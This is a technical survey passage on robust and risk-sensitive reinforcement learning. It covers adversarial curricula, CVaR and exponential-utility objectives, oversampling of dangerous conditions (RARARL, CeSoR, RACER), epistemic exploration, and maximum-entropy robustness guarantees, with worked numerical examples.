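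Their table for Hopper, which varies the weight that the running average gives to past distances, raises a doubt about the explanation. The best setting, 0.5, had a nominal return of 3043 and a return of 2621 under an attack on observations. With the weight at 1, the returns were almost as good, at 2973 and 2566. But at that weight the average never moves from its starting value of zero, so every distance counts as larger than usual and the published formula steadily reduces the adversary's share towards zero. If the code follows the formula, an adversary whose share only shrank was nearly as useful as one whose share adapted, at least in this test. The standard deviations under attack are around 800, too large for these results to settle the question.

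CoDRA gives the adversary a new objective, the ratio of the agent's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared force:

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert w_t \rVert^2\right]}$$

Making a push 10 percent stronger increases its squared size by 21 percent, so the adversary gains only if the agent's cost rises by more than 21 percent. The agent's updates keep the same direction as before. There is no penalty weight to tune, unlike in earlier methods that penalize the adversary's force at a fixed rate.

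If the task has a cost even without a disturbance, maximizing the ratio can favor weak disturbances. For example, if a push of size $w$ leads to a cost of $1 + 4w^2$, the ratio is $(1 + 4w^2)/w^2 = 4 + 1/w^2$, which grows as the push shrinks toward zero. In their implementation, Lee and Lee add 1 to the quantities that scale the two parts of the adversary's update. This is enough to make the adversary push harder in this example, but with a cost of $10 + 4w^2$ it would still push less. The adversary's strength can therefore depend on the scale of the costs, which is unrelated to the agent's capability.

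Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two pendulum tasks. On the double pendulum, it had the lowest cost of the compared methods at every force level, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of changed masses. Its advantage was smaller on the easier single pendulum. The ratio resembles a control-theory measure of worst-case disturbance, but Lee and Lee state that it gives no formal worst-case guarantee.

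### Misjudged capability and unfinished curricula

A good return does not prove that the agent can withstand the disturbance. Suppose an agent learns the detour early in training. It earns 7 in any wind, so a curriculum with a threshold of 5 raises the wind to full strength even though the agent never encounters it. The training log then shows a strong adversary and a satisfactory return. If someone later closes the detour, the agent has to cross the ledge with no experience of wind.

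A learned estimate can also go out of date. Schott and colleagues point out that the agent keeps changing and reaches states on which the critic has no data. The chosen attacks may then shrink to zero or jump to maximum strength, and the agent can lose its robustness or even its nominal performance. To reduce this risk, they continually train the critic on data from the current agent.

Training may also end before the curriculum is complete. When Reddi and colleagues set the limit on each temperature change too low, QARL's adversary was still not fully rational at the end of training. When they set it too high, the adversary changed faster than the agent could adapt, which lowered the agent's return and also slowed the curriculum.

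With DR-SPCRL, a shortfall can remain however long training lasts. The budget stops changing when the two terms in its update rule cancel, which happens at

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} - \varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\,\bar{\beta}}{2c\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, $c = 1$ and an average marginal cost of only 0.01, the gap is about 0.5. A curriculum with a target of 1 would settle at half the intended budget. A larger $c$ narrows the gap, but it also makes the budget's growth depend less on the agent's performance.

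Even a completed curriculum covers only the disturbances the designer targeted. An agent can sometimes withstand more than it met in training, as in the maze and the double pendulum, but each of these is a single task. Relying on this is risky, because the HalfCheetah specialists became less robust to disturbances both weaker and stronger than those they trained on. A curriculum that spends its last stage at one strength could have the same effect. The trainer can check for this by recording the strength actually reached in training and testing the finished agent at weaker and stronger levels.

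## Seeking out high-risk trajectories

A curriculum controls how strong the disturbances are, but the agent usually still learns to raise its average return, which rare disasters barely affect. To teach the agent to avoid these disasters, a trainer can collect more episodes that contain them, give them more weight in the objective, or do both.

Papers on this subject use "risk-seeking" for three different things:

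- Collecting danger: a trainer or an adversary deliberately produces episodes that go badly, so that the agent can learn from them.
- Seeking information: an agent prefers actions whose value it does not yet know, because trying them is how it finds out.
- Optimising for luck: an agent judges an action by its best outcomes and disregards the rest.

These approaches lead to different behaviour on the ledge. A trainer who collects dangerous experience turns up the wind, and the agent may learn from its falls to take the detour. An agent that seeks information crosses the ledge until it knows how often it falls, then picks the better route. An agent that maximises the average of its best 10 percent of crossings values the ledge at 10 even if it falls nine times in ten. Optimising for the luckiest outcomes works against robustness, so the methods below collect dangerous experience or seek information,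 and several combine this with a cautious objective.

### Measuring risk

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, has the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $u$ of episodes. Suppose the agent falls in 2 percent of crossings. The worst 10 percent then contain all the falls, plus successful crossings that make up the other 8 percent:

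$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.02 \times (-50) + 0.08 \times 10}{0.10} = -2$$

The ledge has a higher mean return than the detour (8.8 versus 7), but its CVaR is far below 7, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the detour.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that optimising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, which is 10 here. The adversary would raise the probability of a fall from 2 to 20 percent, and the average return would be $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50 = -2$. CVaR therefore protects against rare events becoming more common but, like any reweighting, not against events that never occur in training.

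Exponential utility is another common measure:

$$U_\beta(G) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]$$

The sign of $\beta$ sets the attitude to risk. A negative $\beta$ gives extra weight to low returns and a positive $\beta$ to high returns. When $\beta$ is near zero, the formula is approximately the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. The table compares the two routes at a fall rate of 2 percent.

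| Criterion | Ledge | Detour | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8.8 | 7 | Ledge |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | −2 | 7 | Detour |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.05 | 3.5 | 7 | Detour |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.05 | 9.6 | 7 | Ledge |

Unlike CVaR, which uses only the worst fraction of episodes, exponential utility uses all of them, but a single very bad episode can dominate the result. At $\beta = -0.1$, one fall contributes as much to the expectation as 400 successful crossings, and the ledge's value drops to about −12.

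### Collecting danger for a cautious learner

Training an agent to be cautious requires examples of failure, but ordinary training produces few. Suppose an agent crosses a windy ledge 400 times, and every gust causes a fall and nothing else does. If gusts strike on 2 percent of crossings, the agent falls about eight times. A trainer who controls the gusts can raise their frequency to 20 percent, which gives the agent about 80 falls to learn from. Although the trainer deliberately makes the crossings more dangerous, the agent may learn from the falls to stay off the ledge.

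The altered data no longer show how often gusts really strike. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each episode's contribution by the ratio of the condition's ordinary probability to its probability in training:

$$w(C) = \frac{D_0(C)}{D(C)}$$

An episode with a gust gets a weight of $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$, and a calm one gets $0.98/0.80 = 1.225$. The weighted average is

$$0.20 \times 0.1 \times (-50) + 0.80 \times 1.225 \times 10 = 8.8,$$

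which is the correct mean. Without the weights, the average would be $-10 + 8 = -2$ and the agent would prefer the detour.

This −2 equals the CVaR calculated earlier, because falls make up 20 percent of the worst tenth of ordinary crossings. Unweighted data therefore suit an agent that should maximise $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$, but not one that should maximise its mean return. If the trainer raised the frequency of gusts to 40 percent, the unweighted average would be −14, which is the CVaR over the worst 5 percent. A trainer who oversamples dangerous trajectories and leaves out the weights therefore chooses a level of caution, perhaps without noticing.

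Weights become unreliable when the sampler rarely samples ordinary conditions. If 99 percent of episodes had gusts, each calm crossing would get a weight of 98, and the estimate would depend on a few episodes. If the sampler never produced calm crossings, no weighting could correct for their absence.

### A cautious agent against a risk-seeking adversary

An adversary that minimises the agent's average return may never cause rare disasters. Suppose it can choose between a headwind that lowers the agent's return by 2 points in every episode and a gust that makes the agent fall in 2 percent of episodes, losing 60 points each time. The gust lowers the average return by only $0.02 \times 60 = 1.2$ points, so the adversary picks the headwind and the agent never experiences a fall.

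Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to RARL. Their alternative, RARARL, trains a cautious agent against an adversary that favours uncertain outcomes. Each player is a version of DQN with ten output heads, which share most of their network but learn from different random samples of the replay buffer. The heads tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. In training, the agent $P$ and the adversary $A$ choose actions by

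$$\hat{Q}_P = Q_P - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P^k], \qquad \hat{Q}_A = Q_A + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A^k],$$

where $k$ runs over the heads, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and $Q_A$ counts the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.

Pan and colleagues refer to this variance as risk, but each head estimates an average return, so the variance measures how much those estimates differ. After thousands of crossings, all ten heads would estimate about 8.8 for the ledge. The penalty would be close to zero, even though the agent would still fall once in fifty crossings. After training, the agent also drops the penalty and acts on the mean of its heads. RARARL is therefore best understood as a way of collecting data, in which the adversary steers into poorly understood situations and the agent tries to steer out. It does not make the final policy risk-averse in the CVaR sense.

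The experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent and the adversary took turns controlling the same car, with the adversary taking one step after every ten by the agent. The reward was small for progress along the track and −2.5 for damage or getting stuck. When the adversary joined from the start, the agent earned no reward, so Pan and colleagues added the adversary only after the first 550,000 steps.

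The table gives the best average catastrophe penalty per episode that each agent reached. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | No interference | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble with random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble with random actions and variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
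| Ensemble with adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| RARARL | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each penalty is 2.5 points, so RARARL's average of −0.1 under attack means one penalty per 25 episodes. The ensemble trained against an ordinary adversary had ten times as many penalties. Random interference was a poor substitute for an adversary because crashing the car takes many deliberate steps in the same direction.

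Adding the variance penalty hardly helped against the trained adversary when the agent had trained with random actions, but adding the variance terms made a large difference when it had trained with a learned adversary. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the adversary's search for uncertain situations. However, the second comparison changed both players at once, so it cannot separate the effect of this search from that of the agent's caution. The paper also doesn't report whether the test adversary was new, so the agent may have overfitted to its training opponent. All the results come from one race track.

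### Sampling dangerous conditions

CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk optimisation), a method from Greenberg and colleagues, changes the conditions in which episodes run and uses no adversary. It is motivated by a defect in the usual way of maximising CVaR.

The usual method runs $N$ episodes, keeps the worst $\alpha N$ and discards the others. With $c$ as the return that separates the two groups, the policy update follows

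$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le c} (G_i - c)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i),$$

where $\log \pi(\tau_i)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions in episode $i$. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, only 20 count. Early in training these may all be failures with the same return. Every $G_i$ then equals $c$, the update is zero, and the policy stays as it is. Successful episodes cannot help because the method has thrown them away. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

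They demonstrate it in a maze with a short and a long path to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1, up to a total of 32. In 20 percent of episodes, a guard on the short path imposes a penalty that averages 32 points but can be much larger. The expected penalty over all episodes is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher CVaR.

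An agent that trained on the worst 5 percent of episodes never learned the long path, although it took that path in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of those long-path episodes were among the worst 5 percent. In most updates, every episode in the worst 5 percent reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned exactly −32.

A larger batch does not solve the problem. Suppose that a fraction $b$ of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and that $b$ is larger than $\alpha$. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

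$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $b = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 400 episodes per update, this is below one in ten million even over a million updates, and it shrinks as $N$ grows.

CeSoR therefore softens the risk level at the start. At update $m$ of $M$, it trains on the worst fraction

$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right).$$

Training begins with all episodes and narrows to the worst fraction $\alpha$ after 80 percent of the updates. On its own this would make the agent less cautious, so CeSoR pairs it with a sampler that makes the conditions more dangerous. Each update has four steps:

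1. Run 20 percent of the episodes under ordinary conditions and the rest under conditions drawn from the sampler.
2. Give the sampler's episodes importance weights, limited to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Find the episodes with the lowest returns and refit the sampler to the conditions in which they occurred.
4. Update the policy on the weighted episodes that fall in the worst fraction $\alpha'$.

The third step is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. In the maze, the sampler controls the probability of a guard and the average payment. It learns from the returns that guards are harmful, so this does not have to be specified in advance. The agent observes only its location. The episodes under ordinary conditions still cover the whole range of conditions, since the dangerous ones may change as the policy does.

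Limiting the weights keeps training stable but biases the result. On the ledge, a gust's weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the estimated mean would drop from 8.8 to 7.8.

CeSoR learned the long path in the maze only when it used both its sampler and its softened risk level. With the sampler alone, the agent did not learn from its successful episodes. When only the risk level was softened, it did learn from them but settled on the short path. Starting from a policy produced by ordinary training also led to the short path. This is good evidence that the agent needs to see both successful behaviour and dangerous conditions, because the short path looks better on average under ordinary conditions.

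In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds. This car chose a new manoeuvre twenty times per episode, with a 0.2 percent chance of an emergency brake each time, so only about 4 percent of ordinary episodes contained one. The objective was CVaR over the worst 1 percent of episodes. CeSoR improved this measure by 28 percent compared with the baselines. Its agent kept a longer distance from the car and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinarily trained agent had. The usual CVaR method did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR.

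In a task of allocating servers to user requests, the usual CVaR method kept eight servers running all the time. CeSoR kept five running and added more when requests peaked. CeSoR had a better CVaR and a smaller reduction in mean return.

Greenberg and colleagues also prove that a sampler that reproduced the worst fraction exactly would reduce the variance of the update to at most $\alpha$ times its usual value, which would make up for discarding most of the batch. Actual samplers achieve a smaller reduction because they usually control only part of the randomness and can choose only from a family of distributions that the designer specifies. The data therefore exclude dangers that this family doesn't cover.

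Once the agent in the maze learns to avoid the guard, guards no longer affect its return, and the sampler gradually goes back to ordinary conditions. This is harmless if training is nearly over, but in longer training it could allow the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues observed. The sampler might respond if the agent returned to the short path, but the experiments are too short to show whether it would.

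### Seeking information

Exponential utility with a positive $\beta$ turns uncertainty into extra value. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, applies it to the agent's beliefs about its environment. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the randomness of the environment itself. If the agent's belief about a value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the utility is

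$$\mu + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Suppose the agent estimates the ledge is worth 5, with a variance of $40/n$ after $n$ crossings. At $\beta = 0.2$ the exploration bonus is $4/n$, which shrinks toward zero as the agent learns the ledge's value. After one crossing the ledge appears to be worth 9, so the agent tries it again. After four, the bonus is only 1, so the ledge appears to be worth 6 and the agent takes the detour, unless the crossings have raised its estimate from 5 to more than 6.

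O'Donoghue's algorithm, ERSAC, measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten reward predictors. It also adds a bonus for random actions, with strength $\tau = 1/\beta$. The policy maximises the optimistic value while a second update adjusts $\tau$ to minimise it. For a one-step problem with entropy $H$, the best setting is $\tau = \sigma/\sqrt{2H}$, and the bonuses for unfamiliar and random actions total $\sigma\sqrt{2H}$. Both bonuses therefore shrink as the agent becomes more certain.

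The main test, DeepSea, is a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and finds the reward only if it goes right at every step. At a depth of 50, random choices succeed about once in $10^{15}$ episodes. An ordinary actor-critic agent solved grids up to a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Adding a fixed bonus for uncertainty raised this to about 50. ERSAC solved grids up to a depth of 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew with the square of the depth instead of exponentially. With a million episodes, it reached the reward at a depth of 250 in 99 of 100 runs. On 57 Atari games, the baseline took 1.8 times as many frames to reach its peak median score as ERSAC took to match it.

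A proven bound on how much reward the agent loses while learning assumes an exact solution to the game between the policy and $\tau$. ERSAC approximates that solution with gradient steps, so the bound does not apply to it.

These results measure how well agents find rewards, and none of the tests perturb the trained agent. This kind of exploration can improve robustness if it leads the agent into situations it would otherwise first encounter after training. But it gives the agent no reason to revisit a catastrophe it can already predict, or to avoid one it can't. ERSAC favors an unexplored ledge over a familiar one with the same expected value, while RARARL's agent uses the same kind of disagreement to favor the familiar one.

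### The case for cautious exploration

Falling does no damage in a simulator but can break a real robot. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a tenth-scale car to drive fast on rough ground outdoors, where a crash may damage the car and require someone to put it back on course. The method is designed to minimize such crashes.

RACER trains several critics, each of which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. It combines these distributions into one mixture and trains the policy to maximise the mixture's CVaR. Suppose that four of five critics predict no falls from the ledge, while the fifth predicts a fall in half of all crossings. Averaging their separate CVaRs over the worst 10 percent gives $(4 \times 10 - 50)/5 = -2$. In the mixture, falls have a probability of 10 percent and so make up the entire worst 10 percent, which gives a CVaR of −50. A single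 pessimistic critic can therefore keep the agent away from a risky action. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the failure, and the CVaR dropped at once while the mean prediction stayed high.

RACER also limits the car's speed. The limit starts low, and training raises it only while faster driving improves the CVaR. A further term in the loss keeps the critics' estimates uncertain for speeds beyond the limit, which the car has never tried.

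The table shows failures during 250,000 steps of simulated training, followed by final speed in metres per second, both averaged over five runs. HalfCheetah failed if it did not stay upright.

| Training method | Car, flat ground | Car, bumpy ground | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 / 5.87 | 363 / 4.23 | 152 / 7.67 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 / 5.93 | 315 / 4.24 | 80 / 7.45 |
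| RACER | 69 / 6.81 | 100 / 4.59 | 11 / 9.61 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 / 6.10 | 165 / 4.60 | 23 / 9.49 |
| RACER without the adaptive limit | 108 / 6.92 | 152 / 4.67 | 26 / 9.35 |

RACER had far fewer failures than SAC and still produced faster policies. On the real car, failures fell from four to two, failures above 2 metres per second fell from two to none, and the lap time fell from 5.9 to 5.2 seconds. The failure counts from the real car are too small to prove much, but those from simulation are convincing. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic trained on data with fewer extreme failures can estimate ordinary returns better.

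More caution is not always better. Performance held up well when the policy maximised CVaR over roughly the worst 10 percent of returns, but it dropped sharply at the worst 5 percent or less. (The paper writes these levels as 0.9 and 0.95, so in its notation an $\alpha$ closer to 1 is more cautious.)

This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent needs as many failures as possible. It doesn't show that an agent can learn without failures, since RACER's simulated cars still rolled over 69 to 100 times. The experiments also tested the policies under their training conditions, with no adversary or change in physics, so they provide little evidence about robustness to new conditions.

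RACER also depends on a safe region where the agent can learn about the dangerous one. A car can learn something about driving fast by driving slowly, so its speed limit can rise gradually. But an agent that takes the detour learns nothing about the ledge, so a cautious explorer might never learn to cross it.

### Changing the attitude as data accumulate

An agent could be cautious while it knows little and become more curious later. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, work this out for problems with a finite number of states. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities, which it updates after seeing new data. Each possible set of transition probabilities gives an expected value for the next state. The agent takes a quantile of these values, at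 level $\alpha$, in place of their average:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ R(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho^{\alpha}\!\left(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right)\right\}$$

Here $\rho^\alpha$ is the quantile over the agent's beliefs about $P$. A level below 0.5 makes the agent pessimistic about what it does not know, and a level above 0.5 makes it optimistic. Song and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the quantile shifts the value of a step by an average of about

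$$z_\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}[V(s')]}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits, sd is the standard deviation, and $z_\alpha$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is negative below $\alpha = 0.5$. Four times as many visits halve the shift.

On the ledge at a fall rate of 2 percent, the standard deviation of the return is 8.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the shift is about −2.2 after 25 crossings and −1.1 after 100. An agent whose estimate is otherwise accurate would value the ledge at 6.6 after 25 crossings and take the detour, but at 7.7 after 100 and cross. However, an agent that takes the detour after 25 crossings never collects the data from further crossings that would reduce the shift enough for it to cross.

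This agent is cautious only about what it hasn't yet learned. After enough crossings, it values the ledge at 8.8 whatever $\alpha$ is, and accepts a 1-in-50 chance of falling. An agent that maximises $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of the return would still avoid the ledge. Designers who want an agent to be cautious about both ignorance and chance need both objectives, or a single one, like RACER's, that includes both kinds of uncertainty.

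To avoid the trap, Song and colleagues change the level during training:

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\left\{1 - \delta\,r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\; \underline{\alpha}\right\}$$

Here $k$ counts the policy updates, $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to a state and action relative to the average, $\delta$ sets the sensitivity, and $\underline{\alpha}$ is the minimum level. With $\delta = 1$ and a minimum of 0.2, an action with an average number of visits has a level of 0.2 after 10 updates and 0.76 after 1,000. An action with a quarter as many visits reaches 0.76 after only 10 updates. The agent therefore becomes optimistic soonest about the actions it has tried least, which may include the dangerous ones. A larger $\delta$ delays this optimism but slows learning.

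The theoretical bound on the total return lost during learning grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the square root of the number of steps. It applies to the loss relative to both the best policy and the best cautious policy at the floor level. The bound holds on average over the environments that the agent considers possible in advance, not necessarily for each one.

Song and colleagues ran two kinds of test, with 100 runs each. In RiverSwim, the agent must move against a current along a chain of states to reach a distant reward. With ten states, agents with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, whereas the agent with the changing level reached the reward. In a variant of FrozenLake, a shortcut leads into a hole 70 or 90 percent of the time, and escaping from the hole takes five attempts on average. The agent with the changing level lost less return there than one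 using posterior sampling, a standard exploration method that acts on one randomly drawn belief at a time. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5 and sometimes better than 0.1. As with RACER, some caution helped but too much did harm, although these are small problems with at most 16 states.

### When danger has to stay in a simulator

CeSoR starts out risk-neutral and becomes cautious, while Song and colleagues' agent starts out cautious and becomes optimistic. The two schedules are compatible because they apply to different kinds of uncertainty and to settings where early mistakes have different consequences. CeSoR's risk level concerns the spread of returns, and its agent trains in a simulator, where early crashes are acceptable. Song and colleagues consider an agent whose early mistakes already matter, for example in a public health programme.

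If a failure could injure someone or destroy the equipment, the trainer can collect examples of it only in simulation. A trainer could not make emergency braking more frequent on a public road, as CeSoR's sampler does in simulation. The trainer must also be able to produce the condition, and nobody can create a gust for a particular crossing. Less direct control is sometimes possible in the real world. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of collecting more driving data at the hours when traffic is most dangerous, which exposes the agent to harder conditions without deliberately causing a crash.

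Training on simulated danger has another problem, since importance weights restore only the frequencies that the trainer assumes. The weights of 0.1 and 1.225 give a mean of 8.8 because gusts strike 2 percent of crossings in the simulator. If they strike 5 percent of real crossings, the ledge is worth 7 and has no advantage over the detour. If real gusts also push harder than simulated ones, the agent may fall in ways that its training never included. Pan and colleagues propose training in simulation and then transferring the agent to a real car, but they ran experiments only in simulation.

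## Broad exploration without an adversary

An agent that has learned several ways of doing a task may still succeed when one of them stops working. A trainer can encourage this by giving the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, without an adversary or any disturbance in the simulator. The bonus usually depends on entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

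### Varied actions and varied states

Policy entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in a single state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the type to which SAC belongs, adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

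The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in CVaR.

State entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over different states:

$$H(d^\pi) = -\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log d^\pi(s)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$.

In a small grid, for example, an agent can reach a goal through either a room two cells wide and six rows long or a corridor of the same length but one cell wide. The agent moves forward one row per step, and in the room it can step into either cell of the next row, so there are $2^6 = 64$ paths through the room and one along the corridor, all with the same reward. An agent that maximizes policy entropy summed over the episode takes all 65 paths equally often, so it uses the corridor in only 1.5 percent of episodes. If it maximizes state entropy instead, it visits the three cells of each row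 equally often and therefore uses the corridor in a third of episodes.

Now suppose that somebody blocks part of the grid after training, and that hitting a wall ends the attempt. The table shows how often each agent reaches the goal.

| What is blocked | Highest policy entropy | Highest state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One cell in the room | 51% | 67% |
| The whole width of the room | 1.5% | 33% |
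| The corridor | 98.5% | 67% |

State entropy protects better against losing access to the room but does worse if the corridor closes. Training for return alone gives an agent no incentive to use more than one path, so a single blocked cell can stop it every time.

### The maximum-entropy guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that policy entropy gives some robustness to changes in the reward and the dynamics. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, later restated the result for rewards with a temperature and an explicit budget $\varepsilon$. If there are $A$ possible actions and the return is an average per step, a policy's lowest return over the permitted rewards $\tilde{r}$ is

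$$\min_{\tilde r}\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \mathbb{E}[r] - \varepsilon - \alpha\left(\log A - \mathbb{E}_s\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\right]\right).$$

The permitted rewards are those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\alpha\log\left(\frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{(r(s,a)-\tilde r(s,a))/\alpha}\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

The last term of the first formula penalizes predictability, since $\log A$ is the highest possible entropy. With two actions, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an agent that always picks the same action can lose up to 1.19 per step, compared with 0.5 for one that picks at random. The most harmful change reduces reward most for the actions the agent chooses most often.

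For changes in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine consider episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards and give the bound

$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge \exp\left(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r) + \log T\right).$$

The left side is the policy's worst return over a set of altered dynamics $\tilde p$. The right side is the maximum-entropy objective under the original dynamics $p$, with $\alpha = 1$ and a more pessimistic reward:

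$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + H(s' \mid s,a)$$

The logarithm penalises uneven rewards. Steps with rewards alternating between 4 and 0.25 count the same as steps with a constant reward of 1, although their total reward is about twice as large. The second term is larger in states where the result of an action is already uncertain. Maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ therefore raises a lower bound on the robust return for $r$.

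The set contains the dynamics for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a)}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Making a likely transition rare uses much of this budget. The limit applies to an average, so an adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

The printed bound seems to lack a term. If every step earns 1, the return is $T$ under any dynamics, but with discrete states and actions the right side exceeds $T$ whenever the policy has any randomness. The inequality can then hold only if the set is empty. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ inside the exponential fixes this, and Ashlag and colleagues subtract it in their later bound for state entropy.

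Eysenbach and Levine prove that $\varepsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, and conclude that a higher temperature enlarges the set. With the extra term, $\varepsilon$ is easier to treat as a budget that the analyst chooses. More entropy then raises the guaranteed return at a given budget, unless the expected pessimistic reward falls by more.

These results don't protect against an arbitrary adversary. If a wall makes a previously possible transition impossible, the ratio that defines the set becomes infinite, so the bound doesn't cover completely blocked routes. It also doesn't cover false observations, and ordinary SAC handled these badly on three of the four robots in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set differs from the standard sets of robust control, and that the pessimistic reward is hard to calculate unless all states are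 equally random. Running SAC on the original reward gives a guarantee for a different reward.

Their experiments also cover cases outside the theorem. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then placed an obstacle in the way. A policy trained with TD3, which learns one fixed action per state, almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

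In a peg-insertion task, the researchers moved the hole and searched for the worst position. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded at shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither agent coped with larger ones. When the robot's mass changed, the maximum-entropy agent with a high temperature was also at least competitive with Tessler and colleagues' two adversarial methods.

All the agents did well when the puck was left alone, but when the researchers displaced it 20 steps into an episode, only the agent trained at the highest temperature withstood the larger displacements. Adding noise to an ordinary policy worked less well than maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, noise helped such a policy get around a new obstacle but also sent it into penalized areas. The maximum-entropy agent acted predictably near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

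### Rewarding coverage of states

Ashlag and colleagues prove a similar result for state entropy. With $S$ states, the worst average reward per step is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \varepsilon - \alpha\left(\log S - H(d^\pi)\right),$$

and the most harmful change takes the most reward from the states that the agent visits most. Suppose there are 100 states and $\alpha = 1$. An agent that divides its time evenly among 10 of them can lose 2.3 per step on top of $\varepsilon$, while one that divides it among 50 can lose only 0.7. At very low temperatures, the permitted changes can lower no state's reward by more than $\varepsilon$. At very high temperatures, only the average reduction over all states has a limit, so the loss can fall on a few places.

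For positive rewards, they also prove a lower bound under changed dynamics:

$$\min_{\tilde P}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[r] \ge \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_P[\log r] + \alpha\left(H(d^\pi_P) - \log S\right) - \varepsilon\right)$$

The set here depends on how the changes alter the agent's visits:

$$\alpha\log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\left(\frac{d^\pi_P(s)}{d^\pi_{\tilde P}(s)}\right)^{1/\alpha}\right) \le \varepsilon$$

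The ratio is again infinite if a state the agent used to visit becomes unreachable, so evidence on blocked routes has to come from experiments.

To estimate state entropy, the trainer compares the states in a batch of runs and pays a bonus for being far from the others:

$$r^{\text{bonus}}_i = \log\left(\lVert y_i - y_i^{k\text{-NN}}\rVert + 1\right)$$

Here $y_i$ contains selected features of state $i$, and $y_i^{k\text{-NN}}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch.

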